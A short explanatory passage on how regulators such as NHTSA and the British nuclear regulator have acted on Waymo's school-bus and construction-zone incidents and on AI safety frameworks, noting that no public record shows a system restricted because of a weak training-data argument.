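NHTSA asked for the number of encounters. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) contains twelve numbered requests to Waymo, covering incidents, video, tests, software changes, causes and how the company detects stopped school buses. NHTSA does not specifically ask Waymo to justify its training data, though the request for all relevant tests and studies is broad enough to cover some of that material.

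Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving after the company's cars had driven into construction zones. Neither the freeway recall report nor the school-bus documents record a refusal or restriction based on a data argument. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by the British nuclear regulator, considers how regulation could safely enable AI in nuclear operations, but it advises on a framework and does not rule on a particular system.

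The decisions in the Waymo cases followed from what the cars did on the road, so they don't show whether a regulator would hold back a system that tested well but had a poor data argument. An assessor may well have told a manufacturer to collect more data without any public record of it.
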